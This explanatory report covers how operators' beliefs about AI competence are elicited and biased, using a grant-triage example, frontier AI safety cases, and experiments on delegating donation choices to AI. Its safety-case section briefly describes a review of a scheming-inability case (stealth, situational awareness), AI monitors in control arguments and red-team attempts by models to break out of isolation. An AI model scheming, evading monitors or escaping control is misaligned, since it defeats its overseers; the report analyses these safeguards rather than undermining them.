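# How operators' beliefs about AI competence are elicited, and how those beliefs can be biased, in deployment decisions and safety cases

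## What does an operator state when judging an AI system's competence?

An operator is anyone who delegates a task to an AI system, deploys it or approves its deployment. Operators need to estimate what the system can do. A competence belief is an operator's estimate of how well the system can do a stated task under stated conditions, including whether it can do the task well enough to be dangerous. Elicitation is the procedure for getting an operator to state this belief and recording it, including the wording of the question, the answer scale, any payment for accuracy and any follow-up. (AI researchers also use the word for prompting a model until it shows its full ability.) Competence beliefs matter both for everyday choices about office software and for safety cases, the structured arguments some AI developers use to justify training or releasing a model.

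In a hypothetical example, a foundation that gives grants to small charities receives 1,000 applications a year. Its manager is considering whether to let a language model do the triage, which means reading each application, sending the eligible ones to a human panel and turning down the rest. Three kinds of operator are involved. The first is a user who delegates, such as a grants officer who has one afternoon to read forty applications and could paste them into the model and accept its sorting. The second is the manager, who deploys the model and decides whether officers may do that and with what checks. The third is the staff at the company that built the model, who approved its release months earlier, probably without having heard of the foundation.

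These people have quite different evidence. The officer sees single outputs, and the manager might run a pilot. The developer's staff have results from many tests, but none on this foundation's forms, and little of what they know may reach the manager. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robotics company in a similar position, which wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a developer's safety case for the model as a component, and that developers do not currently make these available.

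### From "it is good at this" to a belief someone can check

If the manager tries the model on a dozen applications and tells his board that it is good at this, no later result could prove him wrong. His belief can be checked only if he states the task, the conditions, what counts as success, and how likely he thinks success is.

"Triage" might mean checking applications against published eligibility rules or ranking them by merit, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other. The operator needs to define the conditions just as carefully. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how safety engineers first draw a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment, and then limit their claims to particular environmental conditions, the "operational design domain". The foundation would need to decide whether "the system" means the model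 alone or the model plus an officer who looks over its rejections. It might then limit its claim to typed applications in English on this year's form.

A careless statement does the most damage when it sets the success criterion. Suppose the panel would find 100 of the 1,000 applications eligible. If a model rejected all 1,000, its decisions would match the panel's on 900 of them, making it 90% accurate even though it would be useless. The manager would do better to limit wrongful rejections, for example by requiring that the model reject fewer than 5% of the applications the panel would find eligible.

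The probability is easy to confuse with that limit. "95%" could be the model's accuracy, meaning that it handles 95 eligible applications in 100 correctly, or the manager's confidence that it will meet whatever standard he has set. A complete statement gives both: "I am 80% sure that the model, working alone on typed English applications this year, will wrongly reject fewer than 5% of the eligible ones." With 100 eligible applications, the model meets that limit if it makes at most four wrongful rejections. To find wrongful rejections, the panel must also read the applications the model rejected, or at least a random sample of them. Otherwise the errors the manager cares about most go unnoticed and the pilot looks like a success.

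Whether one such statement comes true shows little about the manager's judgement, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If he makes 50 separate forecasts at 80% and 40 come true, he is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 come true, or 60%, he is overconfident.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If the model sorts 850 of the 1,000 applications correctly, an officer who gives every application an 85% chance of correct sorting is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't know which ones to reread. Her colleague gives each of the 800 typed applications a 95% chance and each of the 200 handwritten ones a 45% chance, and the model sorts 760 and 90 of them correctly, respectively. He is also calibrated, and he knows to reread the handwritten applications first.

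A developer that approves five large releases a year would need ten years to collect 50 forecasts about them. Its staff can build a track record faster only by forecasting smaller things, such as scores on individual tests, and skill at that may not carry over to judging whether a model is safe to release.

### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish believing a system is competent from trusting it. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, follow earlier research on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat belief in the machine's ability as only one component of trust. The others are whether the machine can explain itself and whether its actions fit the person's interests and values. The grants officer could think the model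 is highly accurate and still not trust it with an unusual charity whose work the form describes badly.

Reliance is what an operator does with a model's output. If the backlog is long or her manager tells her to, she may rely on a model she distrusts. She may also think the model is excellent and still do the reading herself because she enjoys it.

Lubars and Tan measured perceived ability separately from the wish to delegate, using 1,000 survey responses about 100 tasks. Respondents rated statements about a task on a five-point scale of agreement, then chose among four arrangements, from no AI assistance to full automation. Most preferred to lead and have the machine assist, and the average answer was not full automation for any task. Those preferences predate today's language models and may well have changed. The more durable result is that perceived ability and fit with one's values correlated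 more strongly with the wish to delegate than any measure of motivation, difficulty or risk did.

The study is limited as evidence about competence beliefs. Nobody in it handed over a real task, so it recorded preferences, not reliance. The item on ability read "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task". It used the word "trust", left respondents to decide the conditions and the meaning of "reliably", and did not elicit a probability. No one could score the answers for calibration. The correlation also leaves the direction of causation open. People may want to delegate because they think the AI is able, or think it is able because they want to delegate. Experimenters tested the second possibility in 2026 with decisions about donations.

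### What a safety case contains

Developers' beliefs about a system's competence usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and builders of high-rise blocks have since adopted them.

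*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a safety case for the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The case rests on an inability claim, that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm even without safeguards. The paper distinguishes this from a control argument, in which the system cannot cause the harm given its safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument, in which the system consistently will not cause the harm even if it could.

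The top-level claim in their cyber argument is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Nobody can test that directly, so they first decompose it into routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They then substitute a claim about a test for a claim about the world, so that "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks". A separate side-claim states the assumption that the tasks and test conditions represent real-world conditions. The leaf claims, at the bottom of the argument, rest directly on evidence or judgement. One is that the system did not score above a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline, a tier up from the non-expert, on a particular suite of tasks.

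Unlike the manager's first statement, that leaf claim names a task and a criterion, and the evaluation setup supplies the conditions. It gives no probability, but it hardly needs one because it records the result of a finished test. The uncertainty is in the side-claim, which requires someone to judge how likely it is that a model that fails the tasks would also fail when an attacker uses it. That judgement is a competence belief. Goemans and colleagues accept expert opinion as one type of evidence. They also state their threshold for acceptable risk in words, because they think a number would suggest more rigour than the field yet has.

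The remaining part of a safety case is its defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the argument if sustained. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives real examples. The safety case, from Google's AI laboratory, argued that a model could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers objected that the headline claim, "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader than the reasoning under it, which covered harm through scheming in one internal setting. Like the manager's claim, it described ability without stating the conditions. The reviewers also objected that the argument treated the lack of either stealth or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) as enough for safety. They pointed out that a model with stealth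 alone could still do severe harm, because the information it lacks might appear in the text it works on. Their remedy was to require the developer to show that the model lacks both abilities.

Neither objection proves that the model is dangerous. A reviewer's confidence in an argument can differ from her belief about the system. She may find a safety case badly made but still think the model harmless for other reasons, or accept a polished case without having any view of the model. The second possibility worries Barrett and colleagues. They argue that the existence of a safety case may no longer show that anyone understands it, because people work under time pressure and AI tools now draft documents. They want the decision-maker to state in writing that her own understanding is sufficient, and to support this with tests of whether she can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make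 predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them.

### How developers and institutes use safety cases in 2026

In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) believed that existing models lacked the capabilities behind certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments based on capability tests were enough. It began a programme to sketch safety cases for stronger models, and noted in the announcement that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. Feakins and colleagues think, however, that AI developers have adopted the name more than the method. An aircraft maker bases its safety argument on decisions made throughout design and development, whereas AI developers mostly argue at the point of release that tests found nothing bad. Feakins and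 colleagues warn that this can slide into "paper safety", where the document just rubber-stamps a decision.

OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage, not internal or external deployment. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, adds that a second team member must write a dissent looking for holes in each case, and that every senior reviewer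 holds a veto. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought this far better than current practice, but doubted that all of it together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By 18 November 2026, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, monitoring and alignment, rather than on the model being unable to cause harm, and evaluates whether the combined protections suffice for the model's capabilities and access. Someone must still judge whether the model is competent enough to break out, and OpenAI sets teams of its strongest models to try.

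### Which error is convenient

The grants officer wants to free up her afternoon, and she can delegate the sorting with a clear conscience if she believes the model does it well. The convenient error for her is to overestimate the model, as it is for a manager who has promised his board savings. For release staff making an inability claim, the convenient error is to underestimate the model, because believing that it cannot help with a cyberattack lets the launch go ahead.

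The direction of the bias depends on the claim and on what the person wants, so a job title is only a rough guide. The release staff would like to rate the model's hacking skills low, but they also want to win customers, so they gain from a high estimate of its skill at spreadsheets or legal drafting. If their safety argument relies on control and a second AI system does the monitoring, they gain from believing that the monitor is competent. An officer who fears that the model will replace her has a reason to judge it incompetent.

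Self-serving belief adjustment means moving a belief about competence towards the answer that justifies what one wants to do. An officer who wants to delegate has a motive to do this but may still judge the model accurately. Even so, anyone who designs a correction needs to know which way the motive points. A manager might guard against his officers' optimism by subtracting ten points from each of their estimates of the model's ability. Subtracting ten points from the release staff's estimate of how likely the model is to find a serious vulnerability would make the model look even safer than they had claimed.

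## Do people rate AI as more capable when they want it to decide for them?

Lubars and Tan asked people what they would like to delegate to AI, but nobody in their survey actually delegated anything. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies of the subject likewise measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and seldom observe people relying on AI for a decision with consequences. Such studies are badly suited to detecting self-serving belief adjustment, because people who only imagine a decision gain little by believing the AI is capable.

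In two experiments reported in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech 2026, *European Economic Review*), 5,639 participants could either choose which of two charities would receive a donation or hand the choice over. The experiments varied who would take over the choice and, in the second, whether any money was at stake. Hüholt and Szech concluded that people inflate their view of AI's moral judgement when this helps them justify not choosing. They have strong evidence that people delegate more readily to an AI than to a stranger, but their evidence about beliefs, which matters most to anyone eliciting beliefs about competence, is weaker.

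### The choice and the way out of it

One option was a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy a mosquito net for one child. The other was a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Hüholt and Szech told participants that GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, ranks both programmes among the best. The malaria donation went ahead after 20 seconds unless the participant actively switched to vitamin A. As in the trolley problem, where someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, participants had to weigh helping few against helping many, and doing nothing against stepping in. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten. Participants' own pay didn't depend on the choice.

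Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to either an AI or another participant, whichever they were randomly assigned. Anyone who delegated skipped the choice and never learned which charity got the money. A human delegate had no extra work, because the decision they made for themselves also counted for the person who delegated.

Participants learned nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the answers of participants who made the choice themselves, so it imitated the same people who served as human delegates. Hüholt and Szech argue that details about the AI would probably have made it more attractive, so they call their measured preference for AI a lower bound. But learning that the AI imitated the human delegates might have made it less attractive.

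Participants disagreed about which donation was better. In the first study, 56% of those who chose between donations picked vitamin A. In the second, 59% of the Germans and 65% of the Americans picked the nets. With no agreed right answer, nobody could score the AI's choices as correct or incorrect, or check ratings of its competence against its performance. The experiments can therefore show that ratings were inflated relative to those of a similar group, but not that anyone's opinion of the AI was too high.

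### AI against a stranger

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and used a 2 by 2 design. It varied whether the delegate was an AI or a human, and whether the decision was framed as choosing which charity would receive a donation or which of two donation vouchers the researchers would destroy. Across both framings, 17% of participants delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a human.

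Hüholt and Szech expected more delegation in the voucher version because earlier research had found that people delegate decisions about others more often when every outcome is bad. They found no clear effect. Delegation to AI was 17.73% for giving a donation and 16.24% for destroying one. Delegation to a human rose from 4.52% to 8.96%, but with so few delegators this could have been chance (p = 0.077).

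The second study used samples of 3,949 Americans and 894 Germans, chosen to represent their populations by age and gender and, for the Americans, ethnicity. When participants could delegate to an AI, 27.8% did, compared with 18.32% when they could delegate to a human. The preference for AI didn't differ significantly between the countries or by age, gender or ethnicity.

The researchers tested with another 592 Americans whether people avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. They told one group, in red type, that the other participant had already decided and would have nothing more to do. Delegation to the human barely changed, at 11.6% with the note and 11% without it, compared with 18.6% for the AI.

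These results qualify the finding of algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms humans. The reluctance is especially strong for moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018) found it in scenarios about driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the machine's decisions turned out well, and traced it to a perception that machines can't fully think or feel. Hüholt and Szech's participants, by contrast, had to make the decision themselves unless they delegated it.

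Still, 72% of those who could delegate to the AI in the second study made the decision themselves. The human alternative was a random participant, and someone who had distributed mosquito nets might have attracted more delegators than either the AI or a random participant. Hüholt and Szech reply that expertise matters less in a dilemma with no right answer. That seems fair when the question is whether seven children should count for more than one. But some participants who explained their choices worried about whether families would use the nets, and an expert would know more about that.

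### When the donation was real

The second study dropped the voucher version and independently varied the type of delegate and whether the decision had consequences. In the hypothetical groups, no donation would follow, and participants knew they wouldn't have to name a charity even if they kept the decision. Hüholt and Szech used this to vary the burden of responsibility. Earlier experiments had found that people delegate to other humans partly to shift responsibility. If people do the same with AI, they should delegate more when the decision has real consequences.

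| Delegate | Delegated, real | Delegated, hypothetical | Odds, real | Odds, hypothetical | Hypothetical odds ÷ real odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.74% | 25.92% | 0.423 | 0.350 | 0.83 |
| Human | 15.93% | 20.67% | 0.189 | 0.261 | 1.38 |

Participants delegated more to AI when the decision was real than when it was hypothetical, as predicted, but they delegated less to humans, which the authors had not expected. Overall delegation barely differed between the real and hypothetical groups (22.78% against 23.30%), contrary to the prediction that real consequences would increase it.

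Hüholt and Szech used a logistic regression, which models the odds of an event, to test whether real consequences affected delegation to an AI and to a human differently. The odds are the share who delegate divided by the share who don't. When the decision had real consequences, 29.74% delegated to the AI and 70.26% didn't, so the odds were 0.423. Making the decision hypothetical multiplied the odds of delegating to the AI by 0.83 and the odds of delegating to a human by 1.38. The paper's interaction odds ratio is 0.83 divided by 1.38, or 0.60.

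The paper takes this number, 0.60, to mean that delegation to AI is "40% less likely" when the decision is hypothetical, and Hüholt's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), repeats the phrase. The phrase overstates the fall, because the share delegating to AI fell by 3.8 percentage points, which makes delegation about 13% less likely and its odds 17% lower. The 0.60 is a ratio of two odds ratios. The odds of delegating were 2.2 times as high for the AI as for the human when the decision was real, but 1.3 times as high when it was hypothetical, and 1.3 is 40% smaller than 2.2.

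The human groups also account for more of the interaction than the AI groups do, about 63% on the logarithmic scale that the regression uses. To explain the unexpected drop in delegation to humans, Hüholt and Szech suggest participants might feel that if a human has to decide, they should do it themselves. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The more direct evidence that people use AI to escape responsibility is the rise in delegation to AI from 25.92% to 29.74%, which is modest and has a p-value of 0.036.

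### Responsibility and reasons

After deciding, participants rated how much responsibility they wanted, how responsible they felt, and whether they had a moral obligation to make such a decision. Hüholt's dissertation reports the combined averages on a five-point scale. When participants could delegate to a human, those who kept the decision averaged 3.97 and those who delegated averaged 3.21, a gap of 0.76 points. When they could delegate to an AI, the averages were 4.13 and 3.13, a gap of 1.00. The dissertation interprets the larger gap as a sign that AI relieves people of more responsibility.

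About two-thirds of that extra gap comes from the people who kept the decision, who reported feeling more responsible when the alternative was an AI. The two groups of delegators differed by only 0.08 points. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that the comparison also doesn't show whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who wanted less responsibility delegated.

Other experiments support the idea that people use AI to distance themselves from a bad act. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with another person and let them involve ChatGPT in the transfer, which made the experiment take much longer. Around 35% did so, and they gave away significantly less money than those who didn't. Stingier people may have been keener to involve ChatGPT, so this comparison has the same weakness as the responsibility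 ratings. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that, across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, delegating to AI made people less reluctant to act dishonestly. A person could use an AI in this way without thinking it particularly competent.

Observers seem less willing to excuse people for decisions that involve AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people who judged a bad moral outcome held a human more responsible when their teammate was an AI than when it was another human. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when a decision-maker followed selfish advice, observers shifted more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI one. The difference was tiny (37.8 against 35.7, where higher scores mean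 more responsibility for the adviser), but it was contrary to the idea that AI is the better scapegoat.

The literature is mixed, and Hüholt and Szech also cite an experiment in which people punished a bad outcome less if the decision-maker had delegated to a machine. Dong and Bocian (2024), which they cite, might explain part of the disagreement, because it found that people assign more responsibility to AI for their own transgressions than for other people's. Delegating to an AI may therefore make people feel less guilty without doing much to protect their reputations.

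Few participants who delegated to AI said they did so to avoid responsibility. In the first study's open-ended explanations, 44% of those who chose the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a human, 44% mentioned handing over responsibility and only 3.7% mentioned a better decision. The groups are small. The delegation rates imply that 68 participants chose the AI and 27 chose a human, so the 3.7% is one person.

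Hüholt and Szech read these answers as justifications. A delegator can tell herself that an AI might be wiser than she is, which is harder to believe about a random stranger. But some participants may have sincerely believed this about the AI. The second study replaced the free text with a list of reasons to tick, and people who delegated to AI were again more likely to choose "better decision". If they chose it to ease their consciences, this difference should have been larger when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech's notes suggest that it was, but their regression showed no reliable increase.

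### The belief test

All participants in the second study, including those whose delegate was a human, also rated three statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that an AI could choose between two donations in this situation better than the participant could. The second was that the participant had full confidence in an AI's ability to make a high-quality decision of this kind. The third was "AI can make good moral decisions". The average of the three ratings was the main measure of perceived capability.

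The paper's regression implies that people who delegated to the AI averaged about 3.5, while those who could have delegated but didn't averaged about 2.4. This gap would appear even if nobody adjusted their beliefs, because people who think well of AI delegate to it more, as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found on tasks such as grammar and travel.

Hüholt and Szech therefore ignored what each participant chose. Among everyone who could delegate to the AI, they compared those with a real decision to those with a hypothetical one. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so AI enthusiasts should be about equally common in both. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, something about facing a real decision must have changed them.

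With an AI delegate, ratings averaged 2.81 when consequences were real and 2.63 when they were hypothetical. With a human delegate, both averages were 2.47. In the regression, the effect of real consequences differed between AI and human delegates (p = 0.006).

The difference of 0.18 points is small. The paper reports it as d = 0.17, or 17% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant from the AI group with the real decision would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other AI group about 55% of the time.

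The paper doesn't report ratings separately for people who delegated and people who kept the decision, so it's unclear whether real consequences changed many people's ratings slightly or a minority's by a lot. If they affected only delegators' ratings, and people who kept the decision averaged 2.4 either way, delegators would have had to average about 3.8 when the decision was real and 3.3 when it was hypothetical.

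Hüholt and Szech accept that people who already believe in AI may delegate more, but argue that this can't account for the pattern across the randomised groups. They are right, because prior believers would raise the ratings of the real and hypothetical groups equally, and they wouldn't produce a difference that appears only with an AI delegate. The comparison shows that the situation changed the ratings, but not that people changed them in order to feel better about delegating.

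### Other ways to get the same ratings

Participants with a real decision may have learned something about the AI. A university was prepared to let it direct real donations, so somebody presumably thought it was good enough. Participants in the hypothetical version had no such evidence. An honest participant could therefore have rated AI higher when the donation was real, but only when an AI was on offer, which matches the study's results. Even in the hypothetical groups, people who could delegate to AI rated it 0.16 points higher than people who could delegate to a human. A weaker motive might explain that difference, which would fit the study's explanation, but so might the suggestion that AI is a sensible choice for the task.

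Real stakes may also have made people think harder. The human-delegate groups control for this only in part, because participants in those groups had no reason to think about AI until the rating questions appeared. The tasks also differed. In the real version, participants either clicked a button to delegate or went on to a timed choice between the charities, while in the hypothetical version they selected one of two listed answers and never had to choose a charity. Delegating a real decision could therefore spare participants some effort and time pressure as well as some responsibility. A wish to save effort can't by itself explain why people delegated less to humans when the decision was real, but this possible motive makes it harder to tell which feature of the real version changed the ratings.

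The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings, because participants rated AI after deciding whether to delegate and giving their reasons. Someone who had just ticked "the AI will make a better decision" might well have agreed with a similar statement afterwards to be consistent. There were no ratings from before the choice, so it is unclear whether a higher opinion of AI contributed to the decision to delegate or only justified it afterwards. An organisation could avoid this problem by asking for ratings before the decision is made.

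Participants also weren't paid for accuracy, as they would be under some of the payment schemes used to elicit honest probabilities. Such a scheme would have been hard to apply because there was no correct answer to pay for.

Across all participants, real consequences raised agreement that AI can make good moral decisions from 2.40 to 2.52. Agreement that AI could make a better decision than the participant in this situation rose only from 2.52 to 2.57, which wasn't significant (p = 0.072), although a footnote in the paper states that the changes on all three statements were. This pattern is awkward for the paper's explanation, because people who wanted an excuse for delegating this decision might have been expected to change their answers most on the statement about it. Perhaps they found it easiest to raise their agreement with the vaguest statement. These figures combine the AI and human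 groups, so they can't show whether the explanation is right.

Hüholt and Szech find some support for their account in a separate questionnaire about whether AI has a mind. When the delegate was an AI, real consequences raised ratings of AI's ability to feel, including empathy and guilt, from 1.70 to 1.83, but didn't significantly change ratings of its ability to think and plan. People who object to AI making moral decisions often mention its lack of feeling, so a reluctant delegator would most need to revise that belief. This pattern also counts against the idea that people merely inferred competence from the university's use of the AI, since that should have raised ratings of thinking and planning at least as much. But ratings of AI's ability to feel also rose slightly when the delegate was human, from 1.65 to 1.71, and a rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that chance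 could easily explain the difference between the two increases.

The paper also suggests that people could adjust their beliefs because the AI's ability was so unclear. This report calls that capability ambiguity, meaning the range of beliefs about an AI's competence that the evidence leaves defensible. Every participant had the same lack of information about the AI, so the role of ambiguity is inferred, mainly from earlier experiments in which people exploited ambiguity to behave selfishly. A direct test would be to show some participants how well the AI had done on comparable decisions with known answers, and check whether real consequences still raised their ratings.

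All the group averages were below 3, the midpoint of the scale. Participants with a real decision and an AI delegate were less sceptical of AI than the others, but on average they didn't endorse it. The experiment gives good evidence that facing a real choice with an AI option raises ratings of AI a little. Self-serving adjustment is a plausible explanation, and probably at least a partial one, but this design can't separate it from honest inference or a wish to be consistent.

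### From donors to professional approvers

Of the operators in the earlier grant example, the grants officer is most like these participants, because she too chooses between good causes and can hand the work to a model whose judgement she can't easily check. She might rate its sorting more highly on an afternoon when she wants to leave early. But she sees the model's outputs and may hear later that it rejected a good charity, whereas participants who delegated knew they would never learn the result. That feedback could correct her opinion if she looks for it.

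Hüholt's dissertation reports two further experiments in which participants saw an AI make a decision in a driving scenario and could read an explanation without giving anything up. Most wanted to read it, but in the second experiment, those more concerned with protecting their own view asked for it less often. Participants also asked for it less when the AI had agreed with them.

Staff who approve a model's release are much less like the study participants. They have test results and colleagues who may challenge them, and they usually want a launch rather than relief from a hard choice. Their financial and career interests may be far stronger than any interest created by a $7 donation. They may also expect to answer for the outcome, which should make them more careful if outside observers do hold the human responsible.

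People may delegate differently when they act for an organisation. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) with a fictional layoff decision, in which people deciding on their own behalf were keener to delegate to AI than people deciding on behalf of others. In interviews, the main motive was relief from responsibility. Procedures could matter too. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing simulated drones, warns that restricting overseers' choices can undermine their moral responsibility. Neither study involved real consequences, and neither shows how release staff form beliefs about AI competence.

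The donation experiments also tested only one direction of bias. Participants who wanted to delegate had a reason to think the AI was good. Release staff making an inability claim have a reason to underrate the AI, but Hüholt and Szech didn't test that motive. A closer test would randomly tell some security specialists that a low estimate would let a launch go ahead, then ask all of them how likely a model is to complete a particular attack.

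## Does uncertainty about capability make convenient beliefs easier to hold?

Hüholt and Szech thought participants could inflate their view of the AI because nobody had shown them how good it was. This explanation has three premises. The grants officer wants an outcome, such as a free afternoon. She also wants to think well of how she got it, so she won't give the model the applications if she believes it sorts them badly. And she can raise her opinion of the model only as far as she can defend it given the evidence. If all three are true, thin evidence makes it easier for her to reach the opinion she wants, and a clear record of the model's mistakes makes it harder.

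Economists have tested parts of this argument, mostly with small sums of money and before anyone could delegate to a language model. They have good evidence that people want to profit and still feel decent about it, but less evidence that ambiguity changes what people believe. Experiments with machines have not yet settled whether ambiguity changes beliefs about AI competence.

### Leaving the button alone

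In a dictator game, one player decides how much money both players get. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let dictators either take $6 and give the other player $1, or give both players $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% chose the equal split, although they would never learn who the other player was.

Other dictators saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the $6 option was equally likely to leave the other player with $1 or $5, and they could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Of these dictators, 44% never clicked, and 86% of those who didn't click took the $6. According to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, 63% of dictators who had the button made the selfish choice, compared with 26% of those who saw all the payoffs from the start.

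People who cared only about money would have taken the $6 in both versions, while those who cared only about how the other player fared would have clicked. Dana and colleagues concluded that many dictators were fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They call uncertainty about an action's consequences "moral wiggle room" when it lets someone act selfishly without feeling selfish.

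Later work supports the finding, though the average effect is smaller. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtained information about how their actions affected others, which reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points. They pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, so their estimate is a better guide to the size of the effect than the 37-point gap in the original experiment.

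The effect also depends on the setting. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, American partisans played a version of the game. Selfish choices rose by about 21 points when players didn't know the other player's party and by about 32 when they knew the other player shared theirs. In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment about climate change, the effect seemed larger when less money was at stake, which makes it harder to extrapolate to a commercial launch. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* found no such effect in a bribery game. Its introduction points out that taking the largest bribe may not break a strong norm in some cultures, so people there may not need an excuse to take it.

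Some people stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* compared choices that did and didn't affect the participant's own payment. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.52% were likely to stay ignorant. When they had nothing to gain and had to weigh fairness against efficiency, 20.44% were. When there was no trade-off, the figure was 13.45%. Hüholt and Szech's donation choice most resembles the version with a trade-off but no personal gain, so participants in their study may have wanted to avoid a hard choice, or just to finish the study.

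Dana's dictators also didn't have to believe anything false. Those who didn't press the button could correctly think there was a 50% chance of hurting the other player. Spiekermann, citing his own work with Weiss, suggests that some of them sincerely think fairness demands less when the consequences are uncertain. On that view, they had a lenient rule rather than a biased belief.

Under a stricter rule, a developer could release a model only after showing that it can't help with an attack. The same uncertainty would then be a reason to wait, and staff who wanted to launch would have to become confident that the model is incapable. The button experiments didn't measure beliefs, so they don't show whether staff could become confident without good evidence.

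### Believing that it will probably turn out fine

Haisley and Weber (2010) measured beliefs in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*. In their dictator game, dictators chose between a fairly equal split and an unfair one that gave the other player less and made that player's payment depend on a lottery. Some dictators knew that the lottery had a 50% chance of paying out. Others faced an ambiguous lottery, whose odds they didn't know, although the actual distribution of outcomes was the same.

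Dictators chose the unfair split more often when the odds were unknown, even though people usually dislike unknown odds. They also overestimated what the other player could expect to receive. Haisley and Weber add in their 2005 working paper, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, that dictators' estimates were biased even though they were paid for accuracy, which makes it less likely that they were only saying what sounded good.

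The bias disappeared when dictators were constrained by the attitudes to ambiguity they had held before they had a motive. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the motive caused the bias. If dictators had simply been optimistic about unknown odds, their earlier attitudes would also have been favourable, but they were negative.

The odds may not have to be unknown for people to excuse selfishness. In a bachelor's thesis, Muharam contrasts Haisley and Weber with Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2018), who didn't find that ambiguity excused selfishness more than known risk did. Christine Exley's 2016 experiments on charitable giving also used known risks. Her participants valued lotteries that paid either themselves or a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk much alike when they didn't have to trade their own money against the charity's, but became more averse to the charity's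 risk and less averse to their own when they did.

Exley's participants knew the odds, so they must have weighted the risks differently rather than misjudged them. A grants officer could do the same with a model known to make errors in 10% of cases. She might accept that error rate as normal on a busy afternoon and call it unacceptable when she would rather do the reading herself. Better testing would narrow the range of error rates she could believe, but she could still choose how much the errors matter.

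Beliefs can also be biased when there is a right answer to compare them with. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez that Spiekermann describes, a proposer could split $10 equally, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. The coin favoured the proposer, who would get $6.50 on average. It seemed fair to 81% of proposers but only 51% of receivers. Proposers guessed that 76% of receivers would call it fair, which was 25 points too high, while receivers guessed 46%, which was close. Some of the proposers' error may come from an innocent assumption that others shared their opinion.

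### A small model of a convenient belief

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain such behaviour by treating beliefs partly as assets. A flattering belief about oneself is pleasant and may help with motivation, so people protect it by ignoring, forgetting or reinterpreting evidence. This harms them when the false belief leads to bad decisions.

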